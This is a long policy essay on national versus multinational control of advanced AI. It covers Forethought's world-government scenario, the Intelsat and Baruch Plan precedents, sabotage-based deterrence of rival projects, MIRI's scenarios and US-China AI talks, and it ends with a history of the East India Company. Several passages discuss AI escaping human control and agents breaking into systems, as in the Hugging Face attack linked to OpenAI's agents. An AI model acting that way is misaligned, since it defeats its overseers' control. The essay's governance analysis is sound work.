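The Chinese government has more ways to direct private companies than the US government does. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has branches inside large companies. The state also takes small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. That gave the state more formal influence than the US government got with nearly 10% of Intel.

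Regulators can also act quickly. In November 2020 they stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest public share sale in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant reorganised its business as regulators wanted, whereas Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one.

But the Chinese government does not run AI research as a single project. Chinese developers compete with one another, and a private hedge fund financed DeepSeek. A national AI investment fund launched in 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), much less than American companies spend. The government has concentrated on supporting domestic chips, encouraging other industries to use AI and controlling what chatbots tell the public.

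China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many kinds of AI service to the public. The rules do not cover research systems that the public cannot use, so a company in China, as in the United States, could make rapid progress with an internal model before it faced a release check.

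Chinese officials would have other ways to find out, including the party branches. If they decided to take control, they could order several companies to pool their chips and researchers without formally buying any of them. A Chinese national project could therefore form faster than an American one, and outsiders might find it harder to recognise.

### One project or several?

Even if a government could merge the leading companies, keeping them separate might be better. In Forethought's rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear which option is better, but tentatively guess that a merger would be worse because it would concentrate power.

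Security is one of the better arguments for merging, because a single project gives spies fewer places to attack. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single project protected equally well. But foreign spies would probably concentrate on the single project, and if this raised its risk to 27%, the advantage would disappear. The merged project might also employ as many people as the three companies did, with as many potential leaks. Instead of merging the companies, the government could offer each of them the same protection.

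A merger could also allow more caution. If two American companies are a month apart, the leader cannot spend three months on safety tests without losing its lead. A merged project would face only foreign rivals. Regulation could also allow some of this caution by holding every American company to the same tests. Either way, if Chinese developers are about four months behind, a pause longer than that would let them catch up.

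The effect on China is harder to predict. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) suggests that a faster American project might widen the lead and make the race less intense. It might also persuade China to speed up, leaving the United States with no more time than before. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project, and the people in charge might not want to use a lead to proceed more cautiously. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the "risk of not being first is high", and Trump has promised not to stifle the industry.

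The case against merging is simpler. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to other suppliers. If there were only one project, a government that distrusted its model would have no comparable system to use instead and no independent AI to inspect it with. The project's leaders could also more easily keep the best systems for themselves, which would help anyone planning a coup. Competing companies can still abuse their power, but their rivals have the skills to notice and a reason to complain.

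Keeping several projects seems better for now, because it seems easier to improve security and caution without a merger than to reverse the concentration of power after one. The case for this would be weaker if one company pulled far ahead, because its rivals could no longer check it. Forethought recommends trying to improve whichever arrangement emerges rather than trying to make a single project more likely. Aschenbrenner suggests requiring the Senate to confirm a national project's key officials, so that Congress would at least know the project existed.

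## Could several countries hold control together?

A national AI project would exclude every other country, including the allies that make its chips and chipmaking machines. Several governments could instead run the leading project together. This choice matters more the more powerful the project might become. In a January 2026 note, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it.

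### From AI project to world government

The argument assumes that developers can make AI systems do what they intend, so the project's governing board would control those systems. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project would have a decisive strategic advantage unless others checked it quickly. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

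Forethought also says this might not happen, because progress might stall, competitors might catch up, AI might escape human control, or governments might coordinate in time. It considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that nobody can rule out one fast and concentrated enough to put a single project in charge. That possibility is a reason to plan for a world government, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

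A joint project might be more likely than a national one to end up in control. A coalition could include the whole chip supply chain, and it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies outside it. Its members would share power, but everyone else would find them harder to resist than a single country.

### Forethought's six proposals

If the first project might govern the world, its constitution matters a great deal. Forethought thinks a government should lead it rather than a company, because company boards were not designed to hold political power and have not been tested in that role. If the AI system obeyed the chief executive, he or she would probably become an autocrat. If it obeyed the company's ordinary governance, the largest shareholders would hold power, and the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board. Forethought also expects the government to step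 in even if a company leads, and would prefer that it prepare with allies rather than act in haste.

Several governments should then share the project, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The note illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose any democracy has a 20% chance of having a leader who would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If one government is in charge, the risk is 20%. If four governments would all have to support the attempt, and their risks are independent, the risk is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%.

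The real reduction would be smaller, because the same crisis or ideology can bring authoritarian leaders to power in several countries at once. The model also applies only if no government can act alone. If the weights, the data centres and the soldiers guarding them were all in the United States, an American president might be able to act without the other three governments.

The proposal that only democracies should govern the project is the most contentious. Forethought doubts that the US would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fears that pushing for one could lead the US to go ahead alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

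The arrangement should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people might do it better later with the help of advanced AI.

Until then, each country should have a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. After AGI, a country might increase its population very quickly, through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If each person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. One vote per country would give each person in about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Fixed shares avoid both problems, but they would become less fair as populations changed.

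Finally, the project should give countries outside it large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. A government that expects a rival to rule the world has a strong reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

Forethought holds all six views weakly and says it does not plan to pursue this line of research. It argues only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be. Other considerations could outweigh this one. For example, governments face fewer outside checks than companies do, so a government-led project might concentrate power more.

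### The people left out

The eight surveyed countries that Forethought thinks most likely to join are the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have about 750 million people, 9% of humanity. India, Indonesia and Brazil, three of the largest democracies, are not among them. Including Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would add 23 million people and cause a serious dispute with China.

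Forethought replies that most of the gain comes from avoiding one-person rule. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from there to all eight billion is less than a 100-fold increase. Forethought adds that neither arrangement would represent future people, animals or digital minds. This is an argument for having a variety of moral views among those in charge, and it gives no reason why a Nigerian, for example, should be ruled by a government she cannot vote for.

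China is also unlikely to accept the coalition's authority. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The companion proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, could alarm China further. Most of the proposal's expected benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and preventing the leading member from becoming a dictatorship. China might see little difference between a monopoly held by America and its allies and one held by America alone.

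A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage would struggle to convince outsiders that it would keep its promises, because it could break them. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project, so those countries would have to rely on its members' goodwill or keep some means of retaliating.

### How Intelsat worked

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US had the best communications satellites in the early 1960s but was behind in the wider space race. It wanted a quick success, influence in developing countries and a way to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees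 on its 15-member board, to set up a global system with other nations.

The US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members contributed capital, and their votes depended on their expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the US 60.1% of the votes. COMSAT represented the US and also managed the network.

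The US held a majority of the votes and could block any decision, but it could not make the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision required the US votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra share required fell to 8.5% for decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The US could then proceed with those three partners, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

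The interim agreements also committed everyone to negotiate permanent terms later, and these reduced American control:

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never less than 50.5% | At most 40%, however much the US used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
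| Body with one vote per country | None | Assembly of Parties |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible through an agreed procedure |

European governments had considered threatening to build their own network but lacked the technology. Joining gave them satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data. Their companies could compete for contracts, and members could own the ground stations on their territory. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so Europe accepted weak terms in return for a chance to renegotiate from a stronger position.

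The US needed the other countries too. They had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and every country had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. But the US kept the founding group small. It left the United Nations out of the talks because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that poorer countries would demand equal votes. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed.

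Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and remained small. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

### Why AI would be harder to share

Europe could wait for permanent terms because a communications satellite cannot design a better satellite, so nothing the US did with the network in the meantime would make renegotiation pointless. The permanent agreements took effect eight and a half years after the interim ones were signed. Even at the 2025 pace, effective compute would double 34 times in that period. If one member gained a decisive strategic advantage before the renegotiation, it would have little reason to give up votes. Forethought recognises this difficulty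 and leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against such a member.

Voting rules alone could not keep control shared, because votes do not give a country possession of the system. Members might place some of the data centres in different countries, or make the model impossible to run without several governments' permission. Forethought's companion proposal includes distributed control over compute and weights, but would give the US 52% of the votes. Whoever operated the system day to day might still find a way around these protections.

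AI also has much more military value than Intelsat's satellites did. Armed forces could use Intelsat for ordinary messages and build separate satellites for secret ones. A model that can design drugs and write software may also be able to design weapons and break into computers, so sharing it would mean sharing military technology. Forethought suggests giving a few close allies full access and other members less. But those other members would then be in a weaker position than their counterparts in Intelsat, who received the technical information.

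The US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American launch rocket. Today, private companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips. A joint AI project would need the companies' cooperation or a law that compelled it.

The allies have more to bargain with this time. The US did not need European technology for its satellites, but its AI companies depend on Taiwan's TSMC and the Netherlands' ASML. This might help the allies get better terms, although it could also slow the negotiations. Their position would weaken once American projects had enough chips for a software explosion, so they would do best to negotiate before then.

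### The Baruch Plan

Intelsat succeeded partly because it did not need the consent of America's main rival, whereas an earlier American proposal for nuclear energy did. In June 1946 the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. It would punish violations, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The US would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

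The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs first, objected to foreign inspections and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the agreement of the Soviet Union, which was already developing its own bomb.

European countries had more reason to join Intelsat than the Soviet Union had to accept the Baruch Plan. A European country that stayed out of Intelsat would have lost access to the only global network, whereas the Soviet Union kept its weapons programme by rejecting the plan. The Soviet Union also had little reason to trust that the US would disarm later, and even a disarmed US would still have known how to make bombs.

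Forethought's coalition would have a membership like Intelsat's but an aim closer to the Baruch Plan's. It could start building a shared AI system without China, but to secure a monopoly on AGI it would have to get China to agree to stop developing AGI, or stop China by other means.

### Control by threat of sabotage

States might also restrain one another without sharing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. In the AI version, a state that bids for sole control of superhuman AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

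The rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could hack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, attack the building with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already do enough of this to deter one another. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also propose tighter control of chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

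This would give each major power something like a veto over its rivals' most ambitious projects, but no say in how those rivals used the AI they already had. Small countries with no means of sabotage would not have the veto either.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country knowing when it has been bombed, but a software explosion might give outsiders no such clear signal. Rivals would also have to decide which research counts as a bid for dominance. They could start a conflict over ordinary commercial work if they acted too early, but they might be too late if they waited for proof.

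Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to provide much of the warning, because AI companies are poorly protected against foreign states. But the security that Leopold Aschenbrenner wants for a national project would keep out many foreign spies. A government that better protected its model weights from theft could therefore make its rivals more nervous about how it was using those weights.

Sabotage might also fail. A project can keep copies of its weights in several places and spread its work across many data centres, so destroying one centre might delay it by only a few months. Sabotage mainly threatens the project, not the country's survival as nuclear retaliation does, so a government might accept that risk for a chance at dominance. A missile strike on American or Chinese territory could do far more harm by starting a war between nuclear powers, but each side knows the other would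 hesitate to order such a strike, which makes the threat less convincing.

Deterrence could still be of some use despite these problems. Fear of sabotage alone might lead a government to move more slowly or let foreigners inspect some of its work. But deterrence would be least reliable when progress was fastest, because rivals would have less time to notice the progress and agree on a response.

### MIRI's four scenarios

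Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, place deterrence among four possible futures. Their 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares them:

| Scenario | What governments do | Who has control | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, then use them | States jointly control whether anyone may build advanced AI | States fail to agree, or some cheat |
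| US national project | The US races to build advanced AI and prevent others from doing so | The US government, if the AI obeys | Loss of control, war or a seizure of power |
| Light touch | Leave companies mostly free to develop AI | Several companies, if their AI obeys | Loss of control or widespread misuse |
| Threat of sabotage | Disrupt rivals' projects or threaten to | Each major power can obstruct the others | Escalation, or one project escaping the threat |

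Barnett and Scher favour the halt and consider the risk of catastrophe in the other three scenarios unacceptable. In early December 2026, the world looked most like the light-touch scenario, although the US had added some security controls and testing.

A joint project like Forethought's is not one of the four. Like MIRI's halt, it would require states to monitor chips and prevent secret projects, but it would keep building AI while those controls were in place. Forethought and MIRI disagree mostly about whether AI will obey. Forethought assumes that it can be made to, and asks who should give the orders. If MIRI is right that nobody yet knows how to make AI obey, dividing the votes among several governments would not give any of them control.

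### The US-China AI dialogue

The US and China have started to discuss AI risks, but neither has offered the other any control over its projects. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the US in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

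Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at a Washington summit to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected the two sides to discuss how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how soon, and how to involve more countries.

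An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if AI agents broke into important American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. But the government using the channel would have to know what had happened, and even OpenAI took four days to link the disclosed Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

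In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

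TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The agreement also concerns decisions in war, so it would not stop a company in either country from using AI to build better AI.

The summit did not replace the separate dialogue meeting, which, according to UDN, the two sides had set for 27 November. Public reports do not make clear whether that meeting took place. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported.

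Competition over chips continued throughout the talks. On 16 November the US restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. In December China's foreign ministry warned against creating a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but Alibaba is training its next model on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If Chinese chips become good enough, a coalition of democracies would find it much harder to enforce a monopoly by withholding its own chips.

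## How did trading companies come to rule territory, and how did states take that power back?

Governments designed Intelsat to share a new technology among themselves. In the seventeenth century, by contrast, England and the Dutch Republic gave private companies the powers of a government in Asia, and they later had to take those powers back.

Historians use the term "company-state" for a chartered company that could tax, judge and wage war. The largest was the English East India Company, which lasted 274 years and at its height ruled most of the Indian subcontinent. The politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, who worked for it, remarked in 1833 that it was "strange, very strange" to entrust an empire to a "joint stock society of traders". Stern (2011) quotes the remark in *The Company-State* and tries to make the arrangement look less strange.

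### Why rulers gave companies these powers

In 1600 the English government had neither the money nor the officials to run forts and fleets in Asia. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, point out that European rulers could barely govern their own countries directly. Many sold the right to collect taxes and relied on local notables to keep order. A chartered company cost the ruler very little, because merchants put up the money and bore the losses in return for a monopoly. The idea was familiar because medieval towns, guilds and religious orders had long held similar powers.

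Company-states also had financial and military advantages over their rivals. Merchants had usually pooled their money for a single voyage, and one shipwreck or a fall in the price of pepper could ruin them. A company with permanent capital could absorb a bad year and wait for prices to recover. It also had its own warships and soldiers, so it did not have to hire protection and could attack competitors.

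The other difficulty was getting employees on the far side of the world to serve the company's interests. The English company let them own shares and trade on their own account. Portugal's king ran his Asian trade through officials on three-year terms who gained nothing from higher revenue, and many of them pocketed it. The Dutch company later captured Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands from the Portuguese.

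The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy the model but would not give up control, so investors stayed away. French nobles who owed fines could pay them by buying shares in the royal companies. By Phillips and Sharman's account, a company-state worked only if the ruler gave up control of it.

Elizabeth I granted the English company its charter on 31 December 1600. The historian William Dalrymple, in a 2026 essay reprinted by DT Next, writes that the charter authorised the company to run colonies and wage war from the start. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) describes the company gaining its powers more gradually. At first it could make laws that did not conflict with England's, license traders and use the Crown's ships to fight. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers.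 A few years later Charles II gave it Bombay, which he had received from Portugal in his wife's dowry. By 1677 it could mint its own money.

### A government before it had an empire

Stern argues that the Company governed almost from the beginning, whereas historians used to divide its history into a trading period before 1757 and an imperial one after. Peers (2012) gives some of the evidence in a review of Stern's book. In 1687 the Company set up a town council in Madras modelled on Plymouth's, with a mayor and 12 aldermen, and its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella. By then it had put down a rebellion in Bombay, and it was soon at war with Siam and the ruler of Bengal.

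In 1689 the English East India Company's directors in London told their officials in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India". Srivastava found that they were thinking of the Dutch company, which paid for its forts and soldiers from local revenue.

But the Company was too weak to get its way by force. Its war in India ended in 1690 with the Company paying a fine and apologizing to the Mughal emperor, who ruled about 100 million people and had hundreds of thousands of cavalry. Stern's evidence makes it hard to believe that the Company became a ruler by accident, but it does not explain why the Company succeeded in 1757 after failing so badly in the 1680s.

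Parliament, too, was already uneasy about the Company. In 1693 investigators caught it using its shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament. Its opponents then obtained an act of Parliament creating a rival company, and the two merged in 1709. The Company also needed the Royal Navy's help against pirates and competitors, and Peers notes that it had to give up some independence in return.

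### The Mughal collapse and the conquest of Bengal

The Mughal empire weakened after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. Provincial governors began to keep the taxes they collected and pass their offices to their sons. The Marathas, a rising power in western India, took over large territories, and a Persian army sacked Delhi in 1739. An LSE review of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) treats this collapse as the condition for everything that followed. Instead of one strong empire, the East India Company now faced smaller states that needed money and allies against one another.

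France and Britain were also fighting each other around the world, and their trading companies joined in. According to the National Army Museum, the Company's three armies, based in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, had been only a handful of guards. They began to grow in the 1740s, when the Anglo-French rivalry reached India.

Bengal was one of the richest provinces, and by the late 1720s it supplied about 70% of the Company's trade. In 1756 its new nawab (ruler), Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's fort in Calcutta and took the city. Robert Clive recaptured it in January 1757. He then made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, a nobleman in the nawab's army who wanted the throne.

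The armies met at Plassey in June. *La Bataille de Wandiwash 1760*, a post on the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, puts Clive's army at about 3,000 men and the nawab's at 50,000, of whom only about 12,000 fought, because Mir Jafar commanded many of the rest. Clive's disciplined troops and artillery helped, but Plassey was closer to a palace coup than to a conquest. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid Clive and other officials enormous sums. He also let the Company collect the revenue of 24 districts around Calcutta.

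The Company's army fought a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, where about 7,000 of its troops defeated nearly 40,000. The losing side included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. In 1765 he gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company had to pay him a fixed sum each year and could keep the rest.

Clive preferred to leave a nawab on the throne because other Europeans might refuse to accept the Company as Bengal's ruler. But by 1769 he had openly told Parliament that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country". He said it had 20 million subjects, although Srivastava also cites an estimate of 10 million for Bengal, which was twice the population of England.

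### How taxes paid for soldiers and soldiers won taxes

Before 1765 the Company had bought most of its Indian goods with silver shipped from Europe. After that it could buy them with tax revenue from Bengal. It also used this revenue to pay Indian infantrymen, known as sepoys, who served under European officers. With more sepoys, the Company could defeat a neighbouring state and tax its land, or charge a friendly ruler for protection. It could then use the added revenue to hire more men.

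The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* reports that the East India Company's forces grew from about 18,000 soldiers in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805. The number in Bengal rose from 6,680 to 64,000, in Madras from 9,000 to 64,000, and in Bombay from 2,550 to 26,500.

Popular accounts often give higher totals. Dalrymple's essay says the Company had 200,000 men by 1803, twice the size of the British Army, but this total is hard to reconcile with the figure of 154,500 for 1805. It fits the 1820s better, since a textbook from NIOS, India's open-schooling institute, gives about 200,000 for 1824. Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company* says the Company eventually employed over 250,000, so the figure of 260,000 sometimes given in the press probably describes its last decades.

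Claims about how much territory the Company ruled also need dates. The Arts Desk's *William Dalrymple*, another review of *The Anarchy*, says that the Company held only 9.3% of Indian land before 1799, the year it defeated Tipu Sultan of Mysore. Srivastava writes that it ruled a fifth of the world by 1800, which seems too early. Phillips and Sharman say only that it eventually ruled a fifth of the world's population.

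These conquests were not very profitable for the Company, and the cost of governing and fighting eventually exceeded what they brought in. The Company fought Mysore four times between 1767 and 1799 and the Marathas from 1775 to 1782, and it had to pay its soldiers even in peacetime. Each new province added a border to defend. Phillips and Sharman describe the English and Dutch companies as trapped in "self-reinforcing militarism" because they needed an army to hold their land and revenue from that land to pay for the army.

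### Ten months for an answer

The directors met three times a week in London, but a ship took about five months to reach India. If officials in Calcutta wrote in January to ask whether they should attack a neighbour, the answer would arrive in November, by which time they might have fought the war and made peace.

The directors could still choose which officials to send and dismiss them afterwards, as they did with the whole Bengal Council in 1732. But their general instructions left a lot of room for interpretation. The directors told officials to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. In 1784 Warren Hastings, the governor-general, intervened in one at Delhi anyway, arguing that Shah Alam did not count as a country power because his authority was too fragile.

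Distance also changed the effect of letting employees trade for themselves. An official at a trading post who wanted to get rich had good reason to make the business work, but in Bengal he could get rich much faster by installing a new nawab. Clive alone received £234,000 after Plassey. The officials who decided on wars could keep the gains, while the shareholders paid for the armies and Indians suffered most of the harm.

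### Famine and a bailout

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anarchy* says that the Company's policies contributed to a disaster that cost millions of lives. Nobody counted the dead, but Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Some later historians think the toll was much lower. Hastings also reported to the directors that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. Its collectors had kept revenue up by taking more from the survivors.

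Meanwhile, investors in London expected a fortune. *Investment and Empire in the Later Eighteenth Century* (Bowen, 1989) shows that events in Bengal changed who owned the Company's stock, and that people traded it for political ends as well as profit. Shareholders voted themselves higher dividends. The government wanted a share too, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year. In exchange, ministers put off deciding whether Bengal belonged to the Company or the Crown.

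The Company soon ran short of money, which Srivastava blames on corruption, wars and the loss of the American tea trade to smugglers. In 1772, during a wider banking crisis, it could not pay its debts and had to ask the government for help. The prime minister, Lord North, audited its accounts and offered £1.5 million in return for a say in how it governed India.

### How Parliament took control

It took 85 years to get from North's bargain to direct rule by the Crown. Most of the steps followed a crisis or coincided with the renewal of the Company's charter, when ministers had the most leverage:

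| Step | What prompted it | What the state gained | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | Famine and the bailout | Choice of the first governor-general and his council; sight of the Company's political letters | Its territory, monopoly and most appointments |
| India Act, 1784 | Costly wars and the directors' refusal to remove Hastings | A board with the final say over government in India | Its trade and most appointments |
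| Charter Act, 1813 | Charter renewal and pressure from other merchants | An open trade with India | The China trade and the government of India |
| Charter Act, 1833 | Charter renewal and the campaign for free trade | An end to all the Company's trading | The government of India on the Crown's behalf |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | The Indian rebellion of 1857 | Its territory, army and administration | Its legal existence and a guaranteed dividend |
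| Dissolution, 1874 | The end of the dividend guarantee | No new powers | Nothing |

**The first act** did much less than Parliament might have done. The Commons had passed a motion that territory conquered by British subjects belonged to the Crown. The directors replied that they would rather refuse the bailout than accept the government's terms, and they fought hardest to keep control of appointments. North did not press the question of ownership or touch the monopoly. The government wanted India's revenue, and the Company's trade was the main way of bringing it to Britain.

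Parliament was also poorly prepared. Bowen (2009), in *The policy-makers*, explains that India had hardly figured in its debates before the 1760s, so most members had difficulty understanding the problem. Many members also owned shares in the Company, about 40% of them according to Dalrymple's essay and a quarter according to other press accounts. The two figures may refer to different Parliaments, and neither is reliable enough to base much on.

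By the late 1780s, about 45 MPs, roughly 8% of the Commons, were men who had returned rich from India. Critics called them "nabobs", but they never voted as a bloc. Personal interest probably slowed Parliament down, but the government's own need for the Company's money may have mattered as much. The Lowy Institute's review of *The Anarchy* calls the Company "too big to fail".

The 1773 act made Hastings governor-general but gave him only one vote on a council of five. Three of the other four members came from London and regularly outvoted him for the next two years. The government now had its own people in Calcutta, but they too were far from London.

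The second act came after Parliament tried to remove Hastings. In 1782 it asked the company's directors to dismiss him for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler, the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, because he had started to recover ground in a war with the Marathas and they did not want to replace him in the middle of it.

The following year a new government proposed to give the Company's powers to commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents feared that whoever controlled so many well-paid jobs in India could use them to buy political support at home. George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill and then dismissed the government.

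William Pitt, the next prime minister, avoided this danger by dividing the power. His 1784 act set up a board of six commissioners to supervise how the Company governed India, including its wars, and let the directors keep filling most of the jobs. The act also forbade schemes of conquest, but with little lasting effect. The Company took most of its Indian territory afterwards, much of it under Richard Wellesley, the governor-general from 1798 to 1805. Ministers did not always object, as they worried about the French in India.

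### The trial of Warren Hastings

Hastings came home in 1785, and the politician Edmund Burke persuaded the Commons to impeach him. The trial opened before the House of Lords in February 1788. Tickets sold for as much as £50, and the queen attended the opening.

Burke accused Hastings of abusing his power, but the two men also disagreed about where that power came from. Hastings said his rights over Benares came from the laws and customs of the Mughal empire, not from any act of Parliament. Burke replied that the Company was only a "subordinate sovereign", which could govern in India but answered to the British state that had entrusted it with the task. He argued that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power and that no country had ever meant to do so.

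Before Hastings went on trial, the government had already bailed the Company out and passed two acts to control it. The directors had thanked him unanimously on his return, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795. Dalrymple calls the opening of the trial the moment when the British state finally asserted its power, but the trial mainly publicised the Company's conduct and established that its officials had to answer to Parliament.

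Srivastava thinks historians have paid too little attention to the dispute over the source of the Company's power. After reading the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795, she argues that the state acted partly because the Company had begun to claim sovereignty as its own right. The directors spoke of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" when they petitioned against a rival company in 1698, but only of rights in 1772.

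This is good evidence that the directors had become more assertive. It is weaker evidence that their claims caused the state to act, because between 1750 and 1775 they discussed the subject most in 1773, when Parliament was already threatening their powers. They also still based the rights they claimed on a charter that the Crown and Parliament had granted.

### From trader to administrator

The Company kept its monopoly after the trial because it had powerful friends, helped defend India against France, and brought in a large revenue. But merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow wanted to trade with India themselves, and in 1813 Parliament let them. In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopoly, on trade with China, and told it to stop trading altogether.

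After that, the Company ran India as a contractor for the British government. Shareholders no longer depended on trade, because the 1833 act guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year for 40 years, paid from Indian taxes.

In 1857 sepoys in the Bengal army, the Indian soldiers on whom the Company's rule depended, mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. British forces suppressed the rebellion with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred control of India and the Company's army to the Crown. The Company survived mainly to pay its shareholders a guaranteed dividend, and Parliament dissolved it in 1874 after the guarantee ran out.

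The transfer replaced one foreign ruler of India with another. The Crown kept many of the same officials, and Indians still had no say in choosing them.

### The Dutch company

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, became a territorial power much sooner. In 1621 it attacked the Banda Islands, the source of the world's nutmeg, and World History Encyclopedia reports that it exterminated almost the entire population. By the middle of the seventeenth century, no navy between East Africa and the Americas could match it. By the late eighteenth century, the company's governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands.

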